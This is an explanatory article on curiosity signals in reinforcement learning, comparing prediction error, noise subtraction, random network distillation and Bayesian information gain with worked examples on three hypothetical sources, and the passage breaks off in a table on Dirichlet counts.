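# Information gain, prediction gain and ensemble disagreement as curiosity signals in reinforcement learning: what each measures and what each costs

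## What is a curiosity signal, and what should it tell apart?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act by trial and error, and numerical rewards measure how well it does. A curiosity signal is a reward that the program computes from its own experience, and it is meant to be high when the program learns something about its surroundings from that experience. Researchers have proposed many such signals. Most approximate information gain, a quantity from information theory, but they differ a good deal in how much computation they need and what errors they make.

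### Agents, policies and sparse rewards

The standard set-up, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it, has an agent and an environment that interact in steps. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment responds with a new observation and a reward. The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to make the return as large as possible, the return being the sum of future rewards after a discount for delay:

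G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at the end of a route is worth 0.86 at the start if the route takes 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent prefers the shorter one. The problem is a Markov decision process when each observation reveals the full state of the environment and the next state depends only on the current state and action.

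None of this helps an agent that never receives a reward. In a building, for example, the only reward might lie behind twenty successive pairs of doors, where one door of each pair leads on and the other leads back to the entrance. An agent that picks doors at random gets through about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), and until it does, it has no grounds for preferring one policy to another. Such rewards are called sparse. Even where rewards are common, the agent has to divide its time between exploiting what it knows and exploring what it doesn't. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) illustrates this dilemma with a gambler at a row of slot machines. Testing every machine equally wastes most of the attempts, but the machine that has paid best after a few pulls may not be the best one.

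One remedy is to act partly at random and hope. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contrasts blind exploration with methods that use information internal to the agent to decide where to look, and traces their ancestry to 1976, when Lenat used a notion of "interestingness" to encourage new concepts and hypotheses in mathematics. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first formal versions for reinforcement learning. Belikov also gives a usable definition: a reward is intrinsic if the agent can compute it from what it observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment. In most applications the agent adds this intrinsic reward to the reward that the task supplies:

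total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The weight β has to convert between units, because a game score and a quantity of information are on different scales. It also sets how much task reward the agent will give up to learn. If β is too small, the agent does little better among the doors than it would with no curiosity signal. If β is too large, the agent may keep investigating long after it has found out how to do the task. Some work trains policies on intrinsic reward alone. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) does this on the view that a better model of the environment can help with whatever tasks come later.

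This kind of intrinsic reward should also fall over time, whereas a task reward need not. If the agent gets a large reward for visiting a room early in training, it should get little for returning once it has learned what is there.

### The world model and the posterior

In this literature, the part of the agent that improves as it learns is usually a world model, a learned function that predicts the next state or observation from the current one and the action. It can be written as a distribution p(s′ | s, a, θ), where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and θ the model's parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns the best actions directly from interaction, from model-based reinforcement learning, in which feedback from the environment also trains a local model that the agent can use for planning.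 Curiosity methods instead use the model as a record of what the agent knows, and measure new experience against it. An agent may have a world model only for this purpose and learn its policy model-free.

An ordinary neural network holds one setting of θ. A Bayesian agent holds a probability distribution over all of them. It begins with a prior p(θ), and once it has data D, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior:

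p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) treats the posterior as the learner's state of knowledge. The more sharply it peaks around a few settings, the less uncertain the learner is.

In principle, the posterior makes curiosity signals unnecessary. Murphy shows how to treat it as part of the agent's state, so that the agent plans over its future beliefs as well as future events. Solving this larger problem gives the optimal balance between exploring and exploiting without a curiosity bonus. But the solution is impractical to compute for all but small problems, and Murphy calls the corresponding computation for partially observed environments "wildly intractable". A curiosity signal is a substitute that takes less computation, but it is cruder because it rewards knowledge whether or not that knowledge will ever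 earn a task reward.

### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. For a variable Y with discrete values,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. The term −log p(y) is the surprisal of the outcome y, so entropy is surprisal averaged over outcomes.

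For a continuous variable, an integral replaces the sum, and a Gaussian with variance v has entropy ½ log(2πe v). This entropy depends on the units of measurement and, as Belikov points out, goes to minus infinity as the distribution narrows to a point. For example, a Gaussian with variance 0.01 has an entropy of about −0.88 nats. That number means little alone, but the difference between two entropies of the same variable is meaningful, and curiosity signals use such differences.

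The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution p lies from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

It is zero when the two coincide and positive otherwise. For Gaussians with means μp and μq and standard deviations σp and σq there is a closed form, which Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, list among the divergences that common loss functions generate:

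KL(p ‖ q) = log(σq / σp) + [σp² + (μp − μq)²] / (2σq²) − ½

If p and q have the same width and their means lie one standard deviation apart, the divergence is 0.5 nats. The order of the arguments matters. With p = N(0, 1) and q = N(0, 4), where the second number is the variance, the divergence is 0.32 nats. Swapping the two gives 0.81 nats. When p is the posterior after an observation and q the posterior before it, the KL divergence measures how far that observation moved the agent's beliefs.

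Mutual information concerns two variables, and for present purposes they are the next observation Y and the parameters θ:

I(Y; θ) = H(θ) − H(θ | Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | θ)

Here H(Y | θ) is the entropy that Y would still have, on average, if θ were known. Because the two expressions are equal, the average reduction in uncertainty about the parameters from observing Y equals the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from knowing the parameters. This is useful because predictions are usually much easier to work with than parameters, since a network may have millions of parameters and only a few outputs.

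### Ignorance and noise

Moving one term across turns the same identity into a division of the agent's uncertainty about what it will see next:

H(Y) = I(Y; θ) + H(Y | θ)

The mutual information is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. The conditional entropy H(Y | θ) is the aleatoric part, the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew θ exactly. Alamri and colleagues trace this interpretation to Gal's 2016 work and count it among the most influential frameworks in the field.

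Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as they are whether a coin will land heads or tails. They can look the word up in a dictionary, but no amount of study will tell them how the coin will land.

A single predicted probability doesn't show this difference. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a learner who is certain that a coin is fair with one who knows nothing about the coin and considers every bias equally likely. Both give heads a probability of one half, because averaging over the posterior hides the second learner's uncertainty about the bias. A curiosity signal computed only from the averaged prediction will therefore be the same for both learners. To tell them apart, the signal must also depend on how predictions vary across plausible settings of θ, or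 on how the model changes when new data arrive.

The division can be made with variances or with entropies. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that the choice follows from the loss function. An agent that minimises squared error should measure its uncertainty by variance, and one that minimises the negative log-probability of outcomes should measure it by entropy. Some curiosity signals use variances and others use entropies or divergences, so they may rank the same experiences differently.

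Bickford Smith and colleagues think the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are made to cover too many ideas. They find that researchers have defined "epistemic" uncertainty by density, by information and by variance, then written as if these were the same. Sale and colleagues, quoted by Alamri and colleagues, reply that the distinction is sound and attribute its supposed failures to particular mathematical frameworks. On either view, uncertainty is irreducible only relative to certain things, including the model. Two classes of object may be impossible to tell apart when a learner measures one feature but easy to tell apart when it measures a second. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a richer model can find structure in what a simpler one treats as noise.

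Whether more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty also depends on where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes a case with a hidden bit and two places to take readings. Readings at the first place are fair coin flips unrelated to the bit, while a reading at the second reveals it. A learner that takes readings only at the first place keeps 0.69 nats of uncertainty about the bit, which is epistemic by the formula above, however many readings it takes. One reading at the second place removes all of it. Young uses this case to challenge the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that vanishes with more training data. The result is, if anything, encouraging for a curious agent, because the agent chooses where to take its readings and a good signal would send it to the informative place.

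### Three sources

A small example makes it possible to compare signals by arithmetic. A source has a fixed but unknown value θ. Each time the agent samples the source it gets a reading

y = θ + noise

where the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance s² that the agent knows. The agent's current belief about θ is also Gaussian, θ ~ N(m, t²), so m is its best guess and t² measures its ignorance. Murphy's Gaussian bandit, a row of slot machines with normally distributed payouts, has the same form, except that here the reading is only information and pays nothing. Because the noise variance is known and the model is correct, the disputes about what counts as noise do not arise: t² is epistemic and s² is aleatoric.

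| Source | Ignorance t² | Noise s² | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | learnable and quiet |
| B | 1 | 9 | learnable and noisy |
| C | 0.01 | 9 | noisy and almost fully learned |

By Bayes' rule, each reading adds 1/s² to the precision of the agent's belief, which is 1/t². A reading from A adds 1 and a reading from B adds one ninth, so nine readings from B add as much precision as one from A. After 891 readings from B, the precision of the agent's belief about B would rise from 1 to 100, and B would match source C. The agent would then know θ to within about 0.1, while individual readings would still scatter around it with a standard deviation of 3.

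A curious agent should not sample C, because one more reading would add only one ninth to a precision of 100. An agent that keeps returning to C for its scatter is caught by what the literature calls the noisy TV, a source of endless novelty with nothing to learn. The choice between A and B is less obvious, because the agent is equally ignorant about both. If it can take only one reading, it learns more from A. If it can take as many as it likes, it can learn as much from B as from A, but B takes longer. A signal might reasonably reward the agent's ignorance alone, or it might reward how much the next reading will reduce that ignorance. In either case, the reward for A should shrink as the readings come in, so that the agent moves on.

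Four families of curiosity signal differ in what they reward. Prediction error rewards the agent for observations that its world model predicted badly. Information gain rewards observations according to how far they move the posterior over θ. In neural networks, it can be approximated with variational methods or by the size of the resulting weight change. Prediction gain rewards the increase in an observation's log-probability after the model trains on it. Ensemble disagreement rewards states and actions for which separately trained world models make different predictions.

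The names for these signals are not settled, and "learning progress" is the least consistent. Belikov defines it as the KL divergence between successive beliefs about the parameters, whereas Elmoznino and colleagues use it for the improvement in the model's log-probability. The families of signals differ in what they measure, when an agent can compute them and how much computation they need. An agent can compute disagreement and expected information gain before it acts, but it can compute prediction error and prediction gain only after the observation. Prediction error needs almost no computation beyond training the world model. Exact information gain requires Bayesian inference over all the environments the agent considers possible, which Elmoznino and colleagues describe as generally intractable.

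## What does prediction error reward, and when does it mislead?

Prediction error is the simplest curiosity signal, and there are two common ways to measure it. One is the squared distance between the predicted next state ŝ′ and the state s′ that actually follows:

r = ‖s′ − ŝ′‖²

The other is the surprisal of s′, which needs a model that outputs probabilities:

r = −log p(s′ | s, a)

If the model's output is a Gaussian centred on ŝ′ with a fixed variance v, the surprisal of a one-dimensional state s′ is (s′ − ŝ′)²/2v + ½ log(2πv). Because v is fixed, surprisal and squared error rank observations identically. The rankings can differ when the model also predicts the variance.

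Prediction error can serve as a curiosity reward because a model usually predicts badly where it has little data. The reward for visiting a new place is therefore high at first and falls as the model learns to predict what happens there. But a model also predicts random outcomes badly, and the reward for those doesn't fall with learning.

### What expected surprisal contains

Suppose the agent predicts the next observation y by averaging over its posterior, so that p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ | D) dθ. For any setting θ of the parameters, the surprisal splits into two terms:

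−log p(y) = log [ p(y | θ) / p(y) ] − log p(y | θ)

This is an identity, because the two copies of log p(y | θ) cancel. Now average both sides, drawing θ from the posterior and y from p(y | θ). The average of log [ p(y | θ) / p(y) ] is the mutual information I(Y; θ), which is the expected information gain. The average of −log p(y | θ) is H(Y | θ), the aleatoric entropy. So

expected surprisal = expected information gain + aleatoric entropy

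Elmoznino and colleagues prove this for an agent whose predictions are exactly Bayesian, and point out that the aleatoric term does not vanish as the agent identifies θ.

In a deterministic environment with discrete states, the aleatoric term is zero, so surprisal equals information gain on average, and the agent gets it without computing a new posterior. Noise that is equally strong everywhere also does little harm, because it adds the same amount to every step and doesn't change the ranking of actions, although an agent that can prolong an episode will collect more reward by doing so. Noise that varies from place to place does mislead the agent. Once the agent has learned what it can, information gain is close to zero everywhere, and surprisal is higher in some places only because they are more random.

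The three sources show how early this can happen. The agent predicts that a reading will equal m, its best guess, so its error is

y − m = (θ − m) + noise

The two parts are independent with mean zero, so the expected squared error is t² + s², ignorance plus noise.

| Source | Ignorance t² | Noise s² | Expected squared error | Expected surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.77 |
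| B | 1 | 9 | 10 | 2.57 |
| C | 0.01 | 9 | 9.01 | 2.52 |

Both measures rank C well above A, although there is almost nothing left to learn from C. Information gain makes up only 0.0006 nats of C's expected surprisal, compared with 0.35 nats of A's. An agent that always samples the source with the highest expected squared error would start with B and stay there until B's expected error fell to C's, which takes 891 readings. It would then split its samples between B and C forever. It would never sample A, the quickest to learn, because A's expected squared error is at most 2.

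### Boredom and the noisy TV

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an earlier scheme, which Schmidhuber (2010) dates to 1990, that rewards the controller whenever the world model's predictions don't match reality. The model improves on whatever the agent visits, so the reward there falls and the controller moves on. The 1991 paper also points out that in a non-deterministic environment, the controller will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable. A second problem arises even without noise. Some learnable parts of an environment are harder than others, and an agent would do well to learn the easy parts first, but the size of an error doesn't indicate how soon it will shrink. Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward improvement in the predictions, an early form of learning progress.

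*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) illustrates the flaw with an agent in front of a screen of white noise, an early version of the noisy TV. The same problem can occur in an environment with no true randomness. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) notes that a poor learning algorithm, a model too limited for its task or a partial view of the environment can have the same effect. In each case, the error stays high despite more experience.

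In early work with deep networks, the limits of the model were a problem before noise was. In *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models*, Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015) added a prediction-error bonus to the score in 14 Atari games. A model that predicted raw pixels gave nearly the same bonus at most time steps, so they compressed each frame with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. They then trained a small second network to predict the next frame's code from the current code and the action. They divided the squared error by the largest error so far, and then by a multiple of the time step.

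Dividing by the time step shrinks the bonus over time, which limits how long a noisy source can dominate but also means that a learnable place gives little bonus if the agent reaches it late. Stadie and colleagues report that the bonus gave the fastest learning in 7 of the 14 games, though their table of learning-speed scores shows six. In Bowling, an agent without the bonus kept repeating a throw that knocked down six pins. The model soon predicted that outcome well, so the bonus was larger for other throws, and the best score rose from 68 to about 130. In Q*bert, the bonus lowered the score from 4,649 to about 3,300. The background changes colour after the first level, the model couldn't adapt quickly, and almost every state began to receive the same bonus. Stadie and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every misprediction as a fault in the model, which is correct only when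 the dynamics are deterministic.

### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

If some of what the agent sees is unpredictable and irrelevant, one answer is to stop predicting it. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model will predict the position of each leaf, so an agent whose reward is pixel error will go on watching them. Pathak and colleagues wanted the world model to cover what the agent can control and what can affect the agent, and to leave out everything else. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module works as follows:

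1. An encoder network turns the current state s and the next state s′ into feature vectors φ(s) and φ(s′), each with 288 numbers.
2. An inverse model takes both vectors and predicts which action led from s to s′. Training adjusts the encoder and the inverse model together to make this prediction accurate.
3. A forward model takes φ(s) and the action, and predicts φ(s′).
4. The reward is (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², where φ̂(s′) is the forward model's prediction and η sets the scale.

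The inverse model determines what the features represent. An encoder trained only to make the forward model accurate could output the same vector for every frame, and the prediction error would be zero everywhere. Because the inverse model has to predict the agent's action from the features, the encoder has to keep whatever the action changes, such as the way a corridor shifts across the screen when the agent turns. The leaves carry no information about the agent's last action, so training does not require the encoder to represent them.

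Pathak and colleagues tested the module in VizDoom, a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms where the only reward is for finding a vest. In one test, the agent started 270 steps from the vest, and they replaced 40% of its view with white noise. The agent with the module still achieved a perfect score. A version that predicted pixels had solved the same task without the noise but did badly with it. When the agent started 350 steps away with no added noise, the one with the module solved the maze in two of three runs, while the pixel version and an agent without curiosity never did.

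The features don't quite match the aim. A vehicle driven by someone else can hit the agent, but the encoder may drop it because it may reveal nothing about which action the agent took. The VizDoom test also used the easiest kind of noise to filter out, because the noise was there whatever the agent did. If the agent can switch the noise on, the screen reveals the action, so training favors representing the noise.

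### Curiosity in 54 environments

Burda and colleagues tested both the strength of the signal and this weakness. They trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robotics tasks, a two-player version of Pong and two three-dimensional mazes. The agents never received the game score. They also received no signal when a game ended, because such a signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent can score well just by staying alive. Dying was therefore treated as an ordinary transition back to a familiar starting point, where the model predicted well and the reward was low.

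The study used squared prediction error as the reward, treating it as surprisal under a Gaussian with fixed variance. It compared predictions made in four spaces: raw pixels, inverse-dynamics features like those of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, features from a variational autoencoder, and features from a fixed network with random weights. Ideally, features are compact, keep all the important information and stay the same during training, because changing features make the reward unstable. None of the four options is sure to have all three properties. For instance, pixels are complete and stable but not compact, while inverse-dynamics features are compact but change as the encoder learns.

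Agents rewarded for prediction error in pixel space performed badly in every environment. With inverse-dynamics features, the agent scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and with random features in 70%. (A caption in the same paper gives 71% and 67% for most of the training period.) Inverse-dynamics features beat random ones in only 55% of the games, so a large part of the benefit came simply from having a compact space. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels. When curious agents played both sides of Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

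These results show that novelty and score often go together in games, and Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers make them this way. In Breakout, breaking more bricks produces patterns that the model hasn't seen before. But in some games the curious agent did worse than random play. The results are also weak evidence about how noise affects curious agents, because the games contained little of it. Burda and colleagues did not see agents fall into noisy-TV traps in their game experiments, so they built one themselves.

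Burda and colleagues started with a maze of nine rooms and a single reward at the far end. An agent trained only on that reward never found it, while agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, describe this as giving the agent a remote control. Learning slowed drastically with both random and inverse-dynamics features, but in long enough runs some agents still learned to collect the reward consistently.

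### Random network distillation

Some of the same researchers then tried changing the question that the network has to answer. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), the reward no longer depends on a prediction of the future. The method uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it maps each observation x to a vector f(x). The predictor network trains on the agent's observations to reproduce that vector. The reward is the predictor's error:

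r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The vector f(x) has no meaning in itself, but predicting it is useful because the predictor tends to be accurate on observations similar to those it has trained on and inaccurate on others. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and its error on new images of that other digit fell as the digit's share of the training set grew.

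"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four reasons why a prediction can fail: too little data, randomness in the answer, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best predictor. Only the lack of data is a good reason to explore. Random network distillation removes randomness in the answer because the predictor learns to match a fixed network, which always gives the same output for the same input. It also avoids capacity problems, because the designer can give the predictor an architecture able to represent that network. It does not remove errors caused by imperfect training.

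Burda and colleagues compared random network distillation with a dynamics bonus, which rewards errors in predicting the random features of the next observation, and kept the rest of the method fixed. They tested both on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart. The final mean score was 8,152 with random network distillation, 400 with the dynamics bonus and 2,497 with no bonus. The dynamics bonus did worse than no bonus because of a small amount of noise from "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random. Near the boundary between two rooms, the model could not predict whether one more step would take the agent across, and the agent ended up going back and forth between the rooms.

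The error in random network distillation measures how novel an observation is, much as a count of visits would. Burda and colleagues also derive a Bayesian interpretation, in which the error estimates an ensemble's uncertainty about a function whose true value is zero everywhere. Under either interpretation, the error doesn't measure what the agent knows about the consequences of its actions. In the building with twenty pairs of doors, the agent may have seen every room many times without learning which door leads where. The predictor is then accurate in every room and the reward is close to zero, although a world model would still have plenty to learn.

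Noise can still mislead random network distillation. The fixed target removes randomness from the output to be predicted, but the observation the predictor receives can be random. This hardly matters with a source like C, because each reading is a single number and the predictor soon covers the range of readings. It matters more with a TV that has a large stock of pictures, because most frames are unlike anything in the training data. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that random network distillation explored well in a small grid world and poorly once they added a noisy TV. It also failed in versions of Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders where an extra action replaced the next frame with random photographs.

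### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues keep the squared error and try to remove the part of it that comes from noise. Their network has two outputs, a predicted mean μ̂ for the next state and a predicted variance σ̂² that depends on the current state and action. For each dimension of the state, training minimises

(s′ − μ̂)² / σ̂² + λ log σ̂²

A large σ̂² makes errors cheap, and the logarithm charges for it. With λ = 1 this is the surprisal of a Gaussian, up to scale and a constant. The reward is the squared error minus the predicted variance, summed over dimensions:

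r = (s′ − μ̂)² − η σ̂²

If η = 1 and the predicted variance equals the true noise, the expected reward for each source is t² + s² − s² = t², which is 1 for A, 1 for B and 0.01 for C. The useless source, C, now correctly ranks last. A and B tie because the repaired signal rewards the agent's ignorance without accounting for how slowly a noisy source reduces it.

But the agent has to learn the noise from the same errors. If its prediction misses one reading by 3, it can't tell whether the prediction was wrong or the source is noisy. It can only find out by estimating the scatter of repeated readings, which takes many of them. The sample variance of n Gaussian readings has a standard error of s²√(2/(n − 1)). For source C, with a true noise variance of 9, this is 4.2 after 10 readings and takes about 163 readings to fall to 1, which is the entire reward that A and B should earn. Until then, underestimating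 the noise can give C too much reward, and overestimating it can give a learnable source too little. A network can use data from similar states and so need fewer visits to each, but Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that its variance estimates become less reliable in novel states, which a curious agent is meant to seek out.

A subtler problem is that the predicted variance can include error that comes from ignorance. For a given average squared error e, the training objective is lowest at σ̂² = e/λ, so with λ = 1 the predicted variance approaches the whole of the recent error. In practice, the agent receives a reward for error beyond what the network has learned to expect in that state. This works as long as the predicted mean improves before the predicted variance has risen to match the error.

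In the grid world, an otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random values. An agent rewarded for plain squared error then visited far fewer states, while the agent with the subtraction was almost unaffected. The agent with the subtraction also did better than random network distillation and inverse-dynamics curiosity in the two video games with the photograph TV.

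Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a natural noisy TV in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a car through mazes, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and returns. An agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity learned to keep leaving and returning while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the banks' new positions nor the explosions. In an earlier version of the work, *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) report that the agent's score rose while it was stuck, because new banks sometimes appeared on top of the car. This is a reason for caution about the Atari results in the large-scale study, which use game score as a proxy for exploration. With the subtraction added to the same features, the agent covered more of the maze but scored poorly.

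How well the repair works depends on its settings, at least in the grid world. With λ = 0.1 and η = 1, the agent found 100 new states without the TV and 92 with it. With λ = 1, the value that corresponds to a true Gaussian likelihood, it found 85 without the TV and only 5 with it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute this to the grid world's sparse observations, which make the network less likely to predict variance. Clipping may also contribute. Their grid-world experiments set negative rewards to zero, so even if the predicted variance equals the average error, random errors above it still earn a reward, with no penalty for those below it to offset this. At λ = 0.1, the variance output tends towards ten times the average error, so very few errors are large enough to earn a reward.

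## What is Bayesian information gain, and how is it computed exactly?

Prediction error mixes ignorance with noise, and an agent that tries to subtract the noise has to estimate it from the same errors. Information gain avoids this problem by measuring the change in the agent's beliefs. If p(θ) is the agent's posterior before it sees the outcome y of an action, with the data so far left implicit, and p(θ | y) is its posterior afterwards, the information gain from y is

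gain(y) = KL( p(θ | y) ‖ p(θ) )

An outcome that leaves the agent's beliefs where they were earns nothing, however badly the agent predicted it.

### Three descriptions of one quantity

Before it acts, the agent doesn't know y, but it can average the gain over the outcomes it considers possible, weighting each by its own predicted probability p(y). This average is the expected information gain:

Σ p(y) Σ p(θ | y) log [ p(θ | y) / p(θ) ]

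The outer sum runs over outcomes and the inner one over parameter settings. Splitting the logarithm gives two parts. The part with log p(θ | y) is −H(θ | Y), minus the entropy that the agent expects to be left with. The other part contains Σ p(y) p(θ | y), the average of all the posteriors the agent might end up with. By Bayes' rule that average is p(θ) itself, because an agent can't expect new evidence to push its beliefs in any particular direction. The second part is therefore H(θ), and

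expected gain = H(θ) − H(θ | Y) = I(Y; θ)

The expected KL divergence, the expected fall in parameter entropy and the mutual information between outcome and parameters are equal. Mutual information is symmetric, so H(Y) − H(Y | θ) equals them too. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) recommend this form for planning because it doesn't require computing a new posterior.

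To see the agreement in numbers, suppose an agent has one of two kinds of coin. The first kind lands heads 90% of the time and the second 10%. The agent is 90% sure that its coin is the first kind.

| Outcome | Predicted probability | Fall in entropy (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.82 | 0.259 | 0.066 |
| Tails | 0.18 | −0.368 | 0.511 |
| Average | | 0.146 | 0.146 |

The predictive form gives 0.146 as well: H(Y) is 0.471 nats and H(Y | θ) is 0.325.

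For a single outcome, the two columns can differ widely. Tails leaves the agent at fifty-fifty, more uncertain than before, so the entropy measure is negative, but the KL divergence is large because the agent's beliefs have moved a long way. Caron and colleagues write the gain from one observed transition as a fall in entropy, whereas most curiosity methods use the KL divergence. The divergence is the safer choice as a reward. It is never negative, so it doesn't punish an agent for discovering that it was overconfident. It also stays the same if the model stores, say, the logarithm of a variance instead of the variance, whereas a difference of continuous entropies changes.

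### Before and after the outcome

The agent can compute the realised gain from an outcome only "in retrospect", as Caron and colleagues put it, but it can compute the expected gain for a state and an action beforehand. A model-free learner can use the realised gain as its reward and average over outcomes through trial and error. An agent that plans needs the expected gain because it has to compare actions it hasn't taken.

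The two match on average only under the agent's own predictions. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, a method for neural networks, describe the average as taken over next states drawn from the true dynamics. Those are the states an agent meets, but the average then generally no longer equals the mutual information. If the coin is really the first kind, a toss gives the agent 0.111 nats on average. If it is the second kind, a toss gives 0.466. Weighting these by the agent's beliefs, 0.9 and 0.1, recovers 0.146. The expected gain is therefore correct on average over the environments that the agent's prior describes, but may be far off in the one the agent is in. For this reason, Elmoznino and colleagues state the equivalence only for the case where the agent's prior matches the distribution from which the environment came.

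### The three sources

With Gaussian beliefs, θ ~ N(m, t²), and a known noise variance s², the gain has a closed form. A reading y moves the agent's best guess a fraction K = t²/(t² + s²) of the way from m to y, and shrinks its variance from t² to t²s²/(t² + s²). Putting these into the KL formula for two Gaussians gives

gain(y) = ½ log(1 + t²/s²) + ½ K (z² − 1)

where z is the prediction error divided by the standard deviation the agent expected it to have, √(t² + s²). Under the agent's own predictions z² averages 1, so the second term vanishes and

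expected gain = ½ log(1 + t²/s²)

| Source | t² | s² | K | Expected gain (nats) | Gain if z = 0 | Gain if z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.347 | 0.097 | 2.347 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.003 | 0.453 |
| C | 0.01 | 9 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.0000 | 0.005 |

Information gain ranks A first, whereas squared error ranked it last and noise subtraction tied it with B. For C, a reading nine units from the agent's guess has a squared error of 81 but an information gain of only 0.005 nats, because it barely changes the agent's beliefs.

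An agent that always samples the source with the highest expected gain would take eight readings from A, after which A and B have equal expected gain. It would then alternate between A and B, and would not sample C until it had taken 899 readings from A and 891 from B. At that point, the expected gain from each of the three sources is 0.0006 nats.

The preference for A over B depends on the prior, though. Suppose the agent starts with a flat prior, one so wide that only the data matter. After n readings its variance is t² = s²/n, and the noise cancels:

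expected gain = ½ log(1 + 1/n)

The information gain from the next reading is 0.347 nats after one reading, 0.053 after nine and 0.0006 after 900, whether the source is quiet or noisy. It depends only on the visit count because it measures the relative improvement in precision, and at a given count a new reading improves precision by the same proportion whatever the noise. A ranks above B in the table only because the agent began with the same absolute uncertainty about both, equal to what would remain after one reading from A or nine from B.

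### When the model class is wrong

All of this assumes that some setting of θ describes the environment. In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), David MacKay derives several measures of how informative a measurement will be, and warns that their main weakness may be that they assume the hypothesis space is correct.

An agent that underestimates the noise variance gets an inflated reward. Suppose it believes that B's noise variance is 1 when it is really 9. It expects to gain 0.347 nats from the first reading, but z² now averages 5 instead of 1, so the realised gain averages 1.347. With the correct variance, the average gain would have been 0.053. The excess falls toward zero as readings accumulate, because K still shrinks, although after many readings the gain is about nine times too large.

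The agent can also leave a source too early if its model can't represent the source's pattern. Suppose a source alternates between +3 and −3, and the agent models it as a constant plus noise of variance 9. The agent's estimate of the constant will settle near zero, its information gain will shrink, and it will move on without noticing a pattern that a slightly richer model would learn in a few steps. Caron and colleagues prove that the gain tends to zero as data accumulate, provided the prior gives weight to models arbitrarily close to the truth and a further technical condition holds. The converse is false, because a gain of zero means only that the agent's beliefs have stopped changing, and its model may still be wrong.

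### Counting transitions

In an environment with a small number of states, the agent can learn the transition probabilities by counting. For each state and action it keeps one count per possible next state. These counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one, and each observed transition adds 1 to the matching count. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, give the expected gain from one more observation when the counts are n₁, …, n_S with total n:

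g = log n − ψ(n + 1) − Σ (nᵢ/n) [ log nᵢ − ψ(nᵢ + 1) ]

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm. The formula is again H(Y) − H(Y | θ). The logarithm terms add up to the entropy of the agent's prediction, and the digamma terms subtract the average entropy that would remain if the probabilities were known.

Take a lever that sends the agent either left or right. A flat prior corresponds to a starting count of 1 for each side.

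| Pulls so far | Counts | Entropy of prediction (nats) | Expected gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
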